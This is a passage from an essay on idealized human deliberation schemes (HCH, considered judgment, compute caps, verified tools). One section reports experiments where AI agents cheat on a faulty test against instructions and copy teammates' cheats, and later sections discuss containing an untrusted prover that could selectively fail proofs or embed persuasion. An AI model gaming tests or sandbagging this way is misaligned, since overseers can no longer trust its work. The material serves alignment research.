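Ines is in a worse position than a regulator because the deliberators may have a thousand years to find more efficient algorithms. The computing needed to train a system as capable as Grok 4 has to fall by a factor of 50,000 before it fits under her cap. That would take ten years if it fell by a factor of three each year, and about 114 years if each year's methods did only 1.1 times as much with the same computing. Under separate meters, the time the deliberators spend thinking about algorithms doesn't count against the tools' budget.

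There are two reasons to expect slower progress inside the simulation than outside. First, companies find better methods by running many experiments, and Ines would have to run hers within the same 10²² operations. Second, Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements do little at small scale and more as training runs grow. He illustrates this with invented numbers for a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A group limited to small training runs would gain little from such discoveries and might not notice them.

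Progress must also stop at some point, because every ability requires some minimum amount of computing. Nobody knows what that minimum is, but the human brain provides a rough comparison. A person reaches her early thirties after about a billion seconds. If her brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, that makes 10²⁴ operations, or one five-hundredth of Grok 4's training. At the low end of Carlsmith's plausible range, the total is 10²², the same as the cap in the example. Ines would have to find a substitute for the good start that evolution gave the human brain. Still, a designer who hopes the minimum is safely above the cap would be guessing.

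### What a tight cap costs

The cap would affect Ines's proof searcher first. With 10²² operations and an alphabet of a hundred symbols, it could check every string of up to eleven characters, instead of up to a billion, even if each check took only one step. Each further character would require a hundred times as many operations, so even all of Grok 4's computing would extend the search only to thirteen characters.

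Ines would also lose much of her influence over the AI outside, because she could simulate so little of it. The largest AI data center known to Epoch AI has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each of which performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Ines's entire budget would reproduce fourteen seconds of that data center's work. For anything longer, she would have to reason about the AI without running it, which is also how the AI has to reason about her.

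A cap may even push Ines toward the kind of program that the designers fear. Exhaustive search is wasteful, but she can understand every line of the code and knows why to believe the result. When computing power is scarce, it makes sense to replace such methods with a program that guesses well, and such programs are usually trained. A tight enough cap rules out both, but a wide range of looser caps would allow a trained system that she doesn't understand while still ruling out the exhaustive search that she does. This is perhaps the best argument for Christiano's preference for unlimited subroutines.

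Moral judgment suffers more from a limit on the people's meter. The closest experimental evidence comes from Levine, Franklin and colleagues, in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*. Contractualism is the view that people should act on the terms that everyone affected would agree to under fair conditions. Working out those terms takes effort, and a rule of thumb is often good enough. Levine and colleagues therefore propose choosing, case by case, the method with the highest value of

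expected mutual benefit − cost of using the method.

They measure mutual benefit by multiplying together what each person gains, so an arrangement that leaves someone with nothing scores zero.

A test of the idea used four language models and 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In one, the agent must decide whether to open a research collaborator's protected file on a shared drive when it can't reach the collaborator to ask. In the easy half of the cases, the usual rule gives the right answer. In the hard half, everyone would be better off if the agent broke it. When prompted to find and apply the relevant rule, the models wrote little and did well on easy cases but badly on hard ones. When prompted to imagine a negotiation among the people affected, they were nearly perfect on both but wrote the most. When prompted to choose between these methods, they kept their accuracy high and wrote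 less than when they always imagined a negotiation.

This suggests that people short of time would do worst on unfamiliar questions, where established rules fail. The deliberators exist to answer such questions. But the result is weaker than it looks, because Levine and colleagues wrote the correct answers themselves. They used the outcome of an imagined negotiation as their standard, so it isn't surprising that imagining a negotiation scored well. The prompts changed both the method and the amount of thinking, and the researchers say the causal link between effort and accuracy needs more work.

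The experiment also involved tiny amounts of computation. DeepSeek-R1, one of the models tested, takes about 10¹⁴ operations to write a reply of a thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which at the assumed rate equals a tenth of a second of Ines's thinking. The experiment gives a reason not to make people answer hard moral questions by reflex, but it doesn't show whether the second five hundred years of thinking are worth having.

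A limit on years would stop her from putting off the question indefinitely and leave less time for her values to drift. But the designers must say what happens if time runs out before she finishes, for instance that her last signed draft becomes the verdict. They must also divide the years among the copies, because ten thousand copies would use up a thousand years in five weeks.

### Choosing a number for the tools

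Preventing training isn't enough, because running a finished program takes far less computing than training it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier whose training took about a billion times as much computing as labeling one picture. Training produces software that nobody knows how to write, but after a few centuries the deliberators might know how to write it directly. If an adviser with human abilities needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, 10²² operations would run it for 116 days, which is ample time to talk someone into a bad verdict.

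A designer could try to set the cap too low for such an adviser to speak for even an hour. An hour of speech takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly what a good laptop does in six or seven weeks, and all the deliberators would have to share less than that for as long as they think. Ines could still keep records, do statistics and check proofs that her copies had written, but she could not do much forecasting or large-scale simulation. Even this cap might not be low enough, because it is based on Carlsmith's estimate, which he doesn't offer as a minimum, and because a program could mislead her without having all the abilities of a person. For example, it might only need to decide which of her notes to show her first.

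The same cap would block a detailed climate simulation, which isn't designed to manipulate anyone, but allow the program that sorts her notes. This would happen even if T enforced the cap perfectly, because the number of steps a program takes is a poor indicator of how its output affects the reader.

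## Allowing only copies of the deliberators

A copies-only rule limits who may advise Ines, but not how much computation goes into the advice. Under the strict form of the rule, T only stores text, passes messages and runs H, the model of Ines, on any text she chooses. She loses the proof searcher and the trained assistant from her first week, but she can consult as many copies of herself as she likes.

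A looser rule, "no minds except copies", would let Ines keep the proof searcher. But this is a semantic limit, so designers couldn't enforce it mechanically, even if philosophers agreed on what a mind is. The strict rule only requires T to offer a single instruction. Under that rule, T would not run an edited copy, even if Ines had only made the copy more patient.

### Why a copy deserves more trust than an assistant

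A faithful copy of Ines has whatever in her brain makes her care about what she does. Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, accepts this point, although he disputes most of the plan. He would trust a few people he considers decent, including Christiano, with control of the universe and expect them to give it back. An exact imitation of such a person would deserve the same trust.

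He contrasts this with a program chosen by testing. A test will confirm that a program solves Rubik's cubes, but not that it does nothing else. He imagines one that also switches the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends out mobile phone signals. Ines had this problem with her assistant, but she didn't pick her copies for their score on anything.

The copy has to be good, though. Yudkowsky would still trust an imitation of Christiano that was five IQ points duller but otherwise exactly like him. He would not trust one that merely fooled people into thinking it was Christiano, since it could have any fault that people can't detect. If the designers have little data about Ines, H may resemble her only in the situations they recorded.

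Yudkowsky also argues that imitating someone exactly takes more ability than outperforming them. For example, it would be easier to write a Go program that beat the nineteenth-century master Shusaku than one whose moves a scholar would mistake for his. This is a serious obstacle for anyone who has to build the imitation. Nobody builds it in a hypothetical deliberation, but the AI outside must still predict what Ines would do.

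A faithful copy also has Ines's faults. If she tends to misjudge a certain kind of argument, ten thousand copies of her will too, and a vote won't reveal the mistake. Copies don't bring new information either. Christiano's example is the mass of Mars, which she can't work out through any amount of consultation unless she already has the necessary data.

Shared values should at least make the copies easier to organize than a company, where people compete for credit and hide their mistakes. How much easier is disputed. Early in the Covid pandemic, a group of housemates who trusted one another completely still spent hours each week negotiating what each of them could do. They avoided most of this negotiating by letting people do as they wished and charging them a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection. They had struggled to find out how much each outing mattered to the person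 who wanted it, and ten thousand copies of Ines, each working on a different part of a problem, would have the same difficulty.

### Weak HCH, strong HCH and considered judgment

In *weak HCH*, every question and answer is ordinary text. A copy receives one question, may ask other copies further questions, replies and disappears. She has limited time to read and write, so the messages stay fairly short, and anything she leaves out of her reply is lost.

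*Strong HCH* removes both restrictions. A message may contain pointers, which are references to text stored elsewhere. A copy can pass on a pointer to an enormous archive without opening the archive, or open it one page at a time. Copies also persist, so others can return to them.

*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by Ought, a research group that studied how to divide thinking among many people, describes how this could work. When Ines puts a question to a copy, she gets back an answer and a pointer to the copy's state after answering. She can use the pointer to ask a follow-up question, then use it again to ask a different one, and the copy will have no memory of the first follow-up. This is impossible with real people, but a simulation only has to store the copy's state.

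Persistent copies bring back a risk that weak HCH avoids. Ines could ignore the crowd and question the same copy for a thousand years, and that copy might grow bored or bitter, or adopt values the original would reject. In weak HCH, each copy starts as the same woman and has only a short time to change.

Christiano's *considered judgment* is a third version, which he states without any tree of copies. Let J be a function that reads a file containing a question and returns a file containing an answer, each no larger than a gigabyte. Ines receives a question Q and has a few days to work on it, during which she may call J as often as she likes. Write R[J](Q) for the answer she ends up with. She should do at least as well as J does alone, since she can always pass on J's answer. J is her considered judgment if

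J = R[J],

which means that further reflection with J's help would leave all the answers as they are.

Such a J always exists if it is allowed to answer at random. Suppose Ines decides to answer some yes-or-no question with the opposite of whatever J returns. Neither "yes" nor "no" satisfies the equation, but a J that returns each half the time does. In general, J is a long list of probabilities, one for each possible answer to each possible question. A small change in the list makes only a small change in the probabilities of what Ines will write, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, at least one list matches the probabilities it produces.

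The theorem doesn't guarantee that there is only one solution. If Ines answers question A by asking J about B, and answers B by asking J about A, then the equation holds whether J answers "yes" to both or "no" to both. In Christiano's chess example, Ines can find out whether White has a forced win by asking J about the position after each possible move, and the chain of questions ends at checkmate, which she can recognize herself. But if she forgets that positions can repeat, J can assign any result to a repeating position and the equation still holds.

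Another worry is that a few days may not be enough. Christiano admits that a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than her first reaction. He thinks adults have passed a threshold, because they know to ask how to approach a question before they try to answer it. If he is wrong, more copies won't make up for what each of them lacks.

### How copies run a program

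Copies alone are surprisingly powerful. Hubinger showed that weak HCH accesses EXP, the class of questions a program can answer in exponential time, and that strong HCH accesses R, the class of all questions that some program can settle. In both cases, he has the copies imitate a Turing machine.

A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head over one cell, and an internal state. At each step, the machine's table gives an instruction that depends on the current state and the symbol under the head. The instruction specifies what to write in the cell, whether to move the head one cell left or right, and which state to enter.

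The first proof, in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, has each copy carry out one step and send the whole tape to the next copy. This works only if the tape fits in a message, so the proof reaches only PSPACE. A program that runs for exponential time can fill a tape too long for anyone to read in a lifetime. Hubinger soon found a better strategy, in which no copy holds the tape.

1. The first copy calculates a number N that is at least as large as the number of steps the machine will take. She asks, "What state is the machine in after step N?" A machine that has finished stays in its final state, so it does no harm if N is too large.
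2. A copy who must report the state after step i asks three questions about step i − 1: what the state and the symbol under the head were, what symbol was one cell to the left, and what symbol was one cell to the right. She looks up the instruction in the table. She can then report the new state and the symbol now under the head.
3. A copy who must report the symbol j cells away from the head after step i first asks for the state and the symbol under the head after step i − 1. The table shows her what the machine wrote and how the head moved. If the cell in question is the one the machine has just written on, she reports the new symbol. Otherwise she works out where that cell lay before the move, and asks another copy what it contained after step i − 1.
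4. Anyone who receives a question about step 0 can answer it alone, because the machine hasn't done anything yet.

For example, suppose a copy must report the symbol three cells to the left of the head after step 1,000,000. She learns that the head moved one cell to the right in that step. The cell she wants was therefore two cells to the left of the head before the move, so she asks for the symbol there after step 999,999.

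The number of steps may be exponential in the length of the original question, but writing down a step's number takes only polynomially many digits. For example, 10²⁵ has 26 digits. Each message is therefore short, and each copy only has to look something up in a table and do a little addition or subtraction.

The strategy is very wasteful. The number of copies at least doubles with each step, so a program of a hundred steps would require more than 10³⁰ copies. Most of them answer a question that another copy has already answered. T could avoid nearly all of this work by storing past replies, but a plain tree of copies has nowhere to store them.

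Pointers remove the waste and also raise the result to R. Each cell of the tape becomes a short text with pointers to its left and right neighbors. A copy receives a pointer to the cell under the head, reads the symbol, writes the replacement and passes the next copy a pointer. Each copy does the same amount of work whether the tape has ten cells or 10¹⁰⁰, and there are no step numbers that could grow too long for a message. The copies can therefore carry out any program that eventually stops, using about one copy per step. Ought likewise concludes that a series of people with pointers can compute anything that a computer can.

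Hubinger's results assume that no copy makes a mistake and that the number of copies is unlimited. Under those assumptions, Ines loses nothing by this measure under a copies-only rule with strong HCH, since the copies can run every program that T used to run for her. Unfortunately, those programs include the training run that produced her assistant, and then the assistant itself. T would detect only a great many copies of Ines reading and writing. It can't ban the practice either, because a message containing one step of a program looks like any other message, and whether the steps together form a mind is a question about behavior.

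### Yudkowsky's challenge

Christiano described to Yudkowsky a system in which people live for a single day and pass one another's phone numbers around, without anyone having an overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but sits in a room and follows written rules for arranging Chinese characters, so that the room gives sensible replies to questions in Chinese. Searle used this to argue that a computer doesn't understand what it processes. Yudkowsky instead concludes that if the room as a whole can do something that the man inside doesn't understand, the man's preferences have no influence on it. For example, the room could order dinner in Chinese, but the man would have no way to get the dish he likes.

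In the same way, if good people operate the parts of a Turing machine and none of them knows what it is computing, their goodness doesn't carry over to the result. Allowing them to depart from the rules wouldn't help, because they wouldn't know when to do it.

Yudkowsky turned this into a concrete challenge. Suppose each copy runs for at most a day, starts out knowing arithmetic, and can learn algebra by the evening. How could a group of them invent Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks that depends on calculus? He chose this technique because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would let someone use it without understanding the mathematics. He could see the group succeeding only by operating a Turing machine that ran an AI. He also doubted that any number of people of somewhat below-average intelligence, each living for a day, would ever invent the wheel.

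Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system must have good aims if its parts do. In his view, bad aims come from particular kinds of optimization. He hoped to start with people who aren't doing those kinds, combine them into a more capable group without introducing any, and then repeat. He agreed that well-meaning people can carry out optimization that works against them. He thought the remaining dispute was whether hard thinking divides into pieces that people understand, and he wanted to settle that by experiment.

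Some of the discussion that followed was about knowledge that might be too large for one person to hold. Christiano answered that people can divide up a theory too. If a theory is the only one that satisfies conditions A and B, one person can be responsible for A and another for B. He accepted that a skill someone has learned by practice and can't put into words can't be divided this way, but he thought the group could learn to manage without it. He also expected that if the group came up with a hypothesis that was secretly an optimizer, the members could catch it by dividing up the work of examining its reasoning.

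A critic who feared that the members would become "human transistors" thought the minimum time each would need was somewhere between ten minutes and a week. He was willing to believe that 100,000 scientists with a week each could replace one scientist's year of work, since a newcomer might catch up in a day or two and spend the rest of the week making progress. He thought nobody could catch up in ten minutes.

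Christiano expected to see good demonstrations within a year or two that people can divide such tasks. When somebody asked two years later where the demonstrations were, he said that progress was reasonable but much slower than he had hoped.

The challenge applies to some idealized deliberations more than others. Yudkowsky was criticizing a plan to train real systems, in which each person works for only a day because nobody could collect enough examples of people working for a month. A hypothetical deliberation doesn't need such examples, and in Christiano's 2012 design a copy can study calculus for as long as she likes. Yudkowsky thought that a civilization of long-lived Christianos could do nice things, though he expected it to have troubles too. The challenge applies more to QACI, because its rounds may be as short as a day.

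Ines could also refuse to take part in a calculation she doesn't understand. That would prevent a deliberate attempt to run an AI by hand, as long as she kept refusing. It would help less against an AI that the copies built by accident, for instance by setting up a huge brute-force search among themselves.

### Counting copy-years

Whether copies could really run an AI by hand depends on how many there are. Suppose one copy carries out one operation every ten seconds, without sleeping. That is fast for multiplying two numbers, though perhaps not impossible if she has a good set of printed tables. She then gets through about 3.2 × 10⁶ operations a year. To reach the EU's threshold for large AI models, the group would need

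10²⁵ ÷ (3.2 × 10⁶) ≈ 3 × 10¹⁸ copy-years.

Everyone who has ever lived has had roughly a millionth of that between them.

| Copy-years | Operations by hand | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 × 10⁹ | A few thousandths of a second on a good laptop |
| 1 million | 3 × 10¹² | About three seconds on the laptop |
| 1 billion | 3 × 10¹⁵ | Just under an hour on the laptop |
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 10²⁵ | The EU's threshold |
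| 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 5 × 10²⁶ | Training Grok 4 |

Anything like a modern training run would therefore need three billion times as much computation as a cap of a billion copy-years allows. The cap would also tightly limit the use of a finished program. An adviser with human abilities, running at 10¹⁵ operations a second, could speak for about three seconds, and an hour of its conversation would take more than a trillion copy-years. A smaller program, such as a language model the size of DeepSeek-R1, could write about thirty replies of a thousand tokens, if the copies had somehow obtained one without training it. The copies would also make mistakes. If they made one in every ten thousand operations, the calculation would contain three hundred billion errors, and checking would use up much of the allowance.

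However, the rule excludes AI only if there is such a cap, and trees of copies grow quickly. If each copy lives for a day and consults ten others, a tree with eleven levels below Ines stays within a billion copy-years. With twenty-one levels, it has about enough copies to perform 10²⁵ operations. Weak HCH and strong HCH, as Christiano describes them, have no limit on depth.

Designers can state the cap exactly. T already counts how long it runs H, and Ought describes a way to divide the total. Each copy receives a budget with her question, decides how much of it each of her own questions may use, and gets back whatever the copies answering them don't use.

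In exchange, Ines gets a billion years of human thought, far more than a general compute budget could safely give her. Christiano once guessed that ten levels of copies, where each copy has one day and can ask ten questions, could start without calculus and reach general relativity, at least if they had pointers. That would take about thirty million copy-years. He added that most people are less optimistic.

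She loses large-scale calculation. A proof search run by hand could check every string only up to seven characters, which is too short to be useful, so she would have to find proofs the way mathematicians always have. She could hardly simulate the AI outside, since her whole allowance equals what the largest data center does in a few millionths of a second.

The arithmetic also covers only programs that the copies run one operation at a time. In ten seconds, a person can do much more than a multiplication, such as recognize a face or notice that an argument is weak. Carlsmith estimates that her brain performs some 10¹⁶ operations in that time. An organization that uses its members' judgment therefore needs far fewer people than one that uses them only for arithmetic. A cap of a billion copy-years might not stop such an organization if it began to work toward something that none of its members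 wanted.

### Messages that spread because they persuade

This could happen, for example, through messages that spread for reasons other than being true. Christiano describes an extreme case, an answer V that works like a virus. Anyone who reads V gives V as her own answer to whatever question she is working on. If J returns V to every question, Ines reads V and writes V, and the equation J = R[J] holds. So nonsense would also satisfy an arrangement meant to capture her best judgment. Christiano thinks such an extreme case is unlikely, since Ines can answer some questions without calling J. He finds milder versions more plausible when the copies search through many possibilities or ask questions in circles.

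In a large tree, the message can arise without anyone designing it. A copy far down might abandon her question and argue in her reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is gripping, the copy above her passes it on. Most such messages are dropped along the way, but a large tree produces many, and those that reach the top are the ones that readers found hardest to leave out.

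Some rough numbers show how this depends on the readers. Suppose that each copy consults ten others, that one copy in a million writes such a message by accident, and that each reader is persuaded by it with probability p. There are 10ᵏ copies at a distance of k levels below Ines, and a message from there has to persuade k readers, of whom Ines is the last. The expected number that persuade her is

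10⁻⁶ × (10p)ᵏ.

If p is one in twenty, this number shrinks as the tree gets deeper, and she will almost certainly be safe. If p is one in five, the number doubles with every level, and about one message gets through from twenty levels down.

The formula assumes that the readers react independently, which copies of one woman don't. An argument that persuades one Ines will probably persuade the next, so for any message p may be close to 0 or 1. Ordinary organizations have some protection because their members are gullible about different things. They can also test ideas against the world. Some defenders of HCH think that frequent experiments would keep persuasive errors under control, but Ines has no world to experiment on, and an experiment couldn't show whether a moral argument is sound.

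One remedy is to keep messages short, since a manipulative argument takes space. Christiano has considered versions in which each copy sees fewer than a hundred bits, about a dozen characters. Ought describes a related method called meta-execution, in which no copy reads a risky text whole. A copy might see only that the text is "the question that starts with word #2 and continues with words #3", and she opens the pieces one by one if she needs them. A text that would upset her judgment if she read it whole may be harmless in pieces.

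The drawback is that nobody sees the fragments together. A copy who handles a dozen characters at a time is close to being a transistor, so this protection against persuasion makes Yudkowsky's problem worse. It also keeps Ines from using much of what she is good at, because she can't judge whether a life went well from a list of the words that describe it.

Designers can also forbid questions that loop back. T could attach a countdown to each question and reduce it by one whenever a copy consults another. A copy whose countdown is at zero must answer alone. Her answers then depend only on her, the answers one level up depend only on hers, and so on to the top, so no V can be correct only because everyone else is already saying it. A countdown is trivial to enforce, but it doesn't prevent a copy from writing a persuasive message by accident.

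Some useful reasoning repeats the same steps. Many philosophers test a moral principle against particular cases, then reconsider the cases in light of the principle, until the two agree. With a countdown, Ines can repeat this only a fixed number of times, and she has to accept whatever she has reached when it runs out. This seems a minor limitation if the countdown starts high enough.

Copies could also check one another. Christiano compares this to error correction in computing, which works only if the checking removes more errors than it adds. He is optimistic because copies can examine a piece of reasoning in as much detail as they like. Ought would let a copy call up the entire tree of questions and answers, so that others can look for failures nobody could see from inside one part of it. But if a group can't solve hard problems by dividing them up, it may not be able to inspect a large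 tree that way either.

### People with ten minutes each

Ought also tried dividing problems among real people. From September to November 2018, it ran a relay in which programmers worked on mathematical puzzles from the website Project Euler. Each had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then handed over to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. One typical puzzle was to count the ways of writing one hundred as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. One programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for such a problem.

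The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total, and solved four of the problems. The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of a mistake in one line of code that nobody found in the ten minutes available. On another problem, one attempt missed the correct answer by about one part in a hundred million.

Reading took up the most time. One participant recalled spending his whole turn reading a ten-page document. He did best when an earlier player had left a small job that made sense by itself, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Players also began to label their notes so that others would know which parts to skip, though no one had asked them to.

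These results are weak evidence against very short-lived copies. The players were strangers who worked in sequence and were new to the method, many problems got only a few turns, and there was no proper comparison with people working alone. Copies of Ines would share her habits and abbreviations, and could spend their first century learning how to write notes for one another. The participant who struggled with the long document said that the relay felt like returning to a project of his own after a break. A copy in QACI would be in roughly that position. People do manage to resume their own projects, though they seldom have to do it every ten minutes.

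### What language models do in groups

No one has copied a person, but anybody can run many copies of a language model, and groups of copies sometimes behave in ways that a single copy never does. In 2025 Anthropic reported that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other without a task, nearly all the conversations moved to philosophical questions about consciousness, and most had gone on to spiritual themes by the thirtieth turn. Both copies tended in the same direction, so each reply took the conversation a little further that way and neither copy countered the drift.

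The most detailed evidence comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code failed. An agent could pass it only by writing code that cheated, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit code that failed the test or report the fault.

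In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then let agents see a record of their teammates' work. When the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of those who saw it cheated too. Fewer cheated when the cheat was marked as rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who saw them still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round afterwards to 30% three rounds later, though nobody had marked any cheat as accepted. Cheating occurred in 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor and 2% of the others.

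The agents may have taken the record as permission, or they may have learned from it a method that worked. Vaid has evidence for both. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the team had accepted the approach, which suggests permission, but many also copied cheats marked as rejected, which suggests they learned a method.

Two results bear on the choice between weak and strong HCH, and they favor copies that answer one question and then stop running. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time, so most of the increase did not carry over.

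Warnings helped if they came early. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate reduced this to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. But after the cheat was recorded as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning. For Ines, this is a reason to have a second copy look at a dubious argument before the group builds on it.

The agents based on the same model are exact copies of one another, so they resemble a copies-only group in a way that no human team does. They differ from Ines in most other respects. Developers train models to produce work that evaluators approve of, and in the experiment only cheating earned approval. Ines has no automatic grader, and she won't be tempted to fake a proof to pass a test. But as Vaid points out, psychologists have long found that people follow what others in their group do, and break rules more readily after seeing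 someone else break them. The effect probably has the same direction in human copies, but its size doesn't carry over.

The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. This may depend on the situation, since Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues (2026) found an earlier Claude model copying teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Still, the outcome in a group made up of copies of one person depends heavily on who that person is, and how she behaves alone is a poor guide to how she will behave in a group. Designers who plan to copy Ines could learn more by placing her in a team of actors who have agreed to cut corners and watching what she does by the third week.

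## Allowing only formally verified tools

Under a verified-tools rule, T again runs ordinary programs, but each must come with a machine-checked proof of what it does. That proof gives Ines a reason to trust a *verified tool*, whereas she can trust a copy of herself as far as she trusts herself. The rule is an allow-list, so T can apply it mechanically despite Rice's theorem, provided the designers can specify what the proofs must show.

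### Specification, proof and checker

Verification has three parts. The *specification* states exactly, in a formal language, what the program must do. The *proof* is a series of small logical steps ending with the statement that the program meets its specification. The *checker* is a program that accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, regardless of who found the proof or how.

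George Necula and Peter Lee developed this idea in the 1990s under the name proof-carrying code, so that an operating system could run a program without trusting whoever wrote it. Most of the recent work uses Lean, a language for writing programs, statements and proofs together. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) dates Lean to 2013 and explains that it appeals to mathematicians because none of them can personally check everything they rely on. Lean's checker is called the *kernel*.

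A sorting program is a good first example. Its specification requires that, for every list of numbers, the output is in ascending order and contains every number exactly as often as the input does. The second condition is easy to forget, but without it a program that always returned an empty list would pass.

One simple sorting program sets the first number in a list aside, sorts the rest the same way, and then inserts the first number just before the earliest number that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. The proof that it sorts correctly is by induction on the length of the list.

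1. An empty list is already sorted, and the program returns it unchanged.
2. Suppose the program handles every list of n numbers correctly. Given n + 1 numbers, it sets the first aside (call it a) and sorts the other n, correctly by assumption.
3. After the insertion, everything before a is smaller than a, and everything after it is at least as large. The list is therefore in order. The program has added a once and changed nothing else, so the counts are right too.
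4. The program is therefore correct for lists of n + 1 numbers, and so for lists of every length.

Testing could not show this, because there are infinitely many lists. Much larger programs have also been proved correct. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, reported that a general-purpose AI had translated zlib, a widely used file-compression program, into Lean and proved it correct for every possible input. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, notes that people had not expected this to be possible yet.

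Someone still has to choose the specifications. If Ines may choose them freely, she can specify that a program "returns some text", prove this of the assistant she trained in her first week, and run the assistant. Requiring specifications that allow only one output for each input doesn't help. She can make "Reply as the highest-scoring program on this list of questions would reply" that exact, and it describes an assistant she has just as much reason to fear. So the designers have to write a list of permitted specifications in advance, or let Ines and her copies approve each new one. T can enforce a list. If Ines approves the specifications, the rule depends on her judgment, although she only has to judge a page of definitions rather than a trained program.

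### An honest adviser

Suppose Ines wants to replace that assistant with one that is provably honest. She might start with the specification "every sentence it writes is true". A formal language can express what that means for a sentence about prime numbers, but nobody knows how to express it for "betraying a friend is worse than letting a stranger die".

Requiring an adviser to say only true things isn't enough either. An adviser that wanted her to reject a theory could list its eleven real defects and never mention that the rival theory has forty. She could also require that the reply leave out nothing important, but then she needs a formula for importance. She could require that her beliefs be more accurate after she reads the reply than before, but then she needs one formula that reads beliefs out of her brain and another that determines which beliefs are accurate. *Agent Foundations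 for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) predicts trouble for any attempt of this kind, because an agent penalized for deception has a reason to look for deceptive behavior that falls outside the technical definition.

They also contrast a military drone with an artificial general. Existing methods could verify that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement. A general runs a whole war and is useful because it thinks of things its superiors didn't, so it is much harder to say in advance how it should behave. An adviser on ethics is more like the general than the drone.

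In Christiano's design, unlike in the ordinary world, a formal specification can refer to a person's judgment, because H, the model of Ines, is a mathematical object. A specification could require that if ten copies of Ines spent a year examining a reply and the reasoning behind it, at least nine would say that it isn't misleading. But there may be no way to prove that a reply meets this specification except by running the ten copies for a year. Verification would then be much the same as asking the copies, and an argument that fools one of them will probably fool the rest.

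### Languages in which every program halts

A weaker version of the rule restricts the programming language instead of requiring a proof for each program. Some languages allow a loop only if the program fixes the number of rounds before the loop begins. Others let a program call itself only on a smaller piece of its input, as the sorting program does when it sorts a shorter list. Every program in such a language eventually stops. The limit is syntactic and easy to enforce, because T can check that a program belongs to the language by reading its text.

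The restriction excludes some harmless programs. If the language's programs are numbered P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, one such excluded program takes a number n, runs Pₙ on n, and adds one to the result. It always stops, because each Pₙ does, but it can't be in the language. If it were P₇₀, then on the input 70 it would have to return one more than it returns. For the same reason, Ines can't write a complete interpreter for the language in the language itself.

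Requiring proof that every program halts would hardly restrict the deliberator. She can write an interpreter that stops after 10¹⁰⁰ steps, which is enough for any program she is likely to think of. In terms of complexity classes, she keeps all of PSPACE, EXP and NEXP and loses only part of R. The rule would address Christiano's worry about a program that hangs forever, but it would give almost no protection against a bad adviser. Her training run would pass because she can fix the number of rounds beforehand, and the assistant would pass because it finishes each reply.

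### A prover that nobody trusts

A more ambitious version of the proposal lets Ines use a program she has good reason to distrust. She trains a very capable *prover*, a system that searches for proofs, and isolates it. The prover receives only a formal statement, and its output goes directly to the checker. If the checker accepts the proof, T shows her the word "proved"; otherwise, she learns only that the prover failed.

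The prover has no proof of good behavior, and it may have any aims. But the prover and the checker together form a program with a simple specification: whenever it prints "proved", a valid proof exists. One can verify that the program meets this specification without knowing anything about the prover, so the combination satisfies the rule even though the prover alone doesn't.

Outside a simulation, it is hard to be sure that a program is fully contained. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which an evolutionary search, meant to design an oscillator, used the tracks on a circuit board as a radio, amplifying signals from nearby computers. T has no circuit board, and the designers define exactly what a program on T can read and write, so a prover there has only the channels they give it.

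The prover can still choose which statements to prove. If Ines submits a hundred true statements, it could prove those that support one moral theory and deliberately fail to prove those that support another. She should therefore treat a failure as no evidence for or against the statement. The proof itself is more dangerous to her than the verdict on it, because the prover can put an argument or an appeal in the names and comments of a long proof. A cautious rule would therefore show her only the verdict.

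If T is unlimited, the deliberator doesn't need an untrusted prover, because the proof searcher from her first week has no aims and is easy to verify. An untrusted prover becomes useful when a compute budget rules out the proof searcher.

### What got through the gate in 2026

Companies have already built roughly this arrangement. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a system from Axiom that translates a problem into Lean and searches for a proof, while a separate checker verifies each step. Results from 2026 give some idea of how much mathematics Ines could still get under a rule that released only checked proofs.

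Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that an internal model at Anthropic formalized a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September. The theorem was the last item on a list of a hundred that people had used to test such systems for twenty years. The code is 13 million lines long.

On October 6 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all from an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and that 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof.

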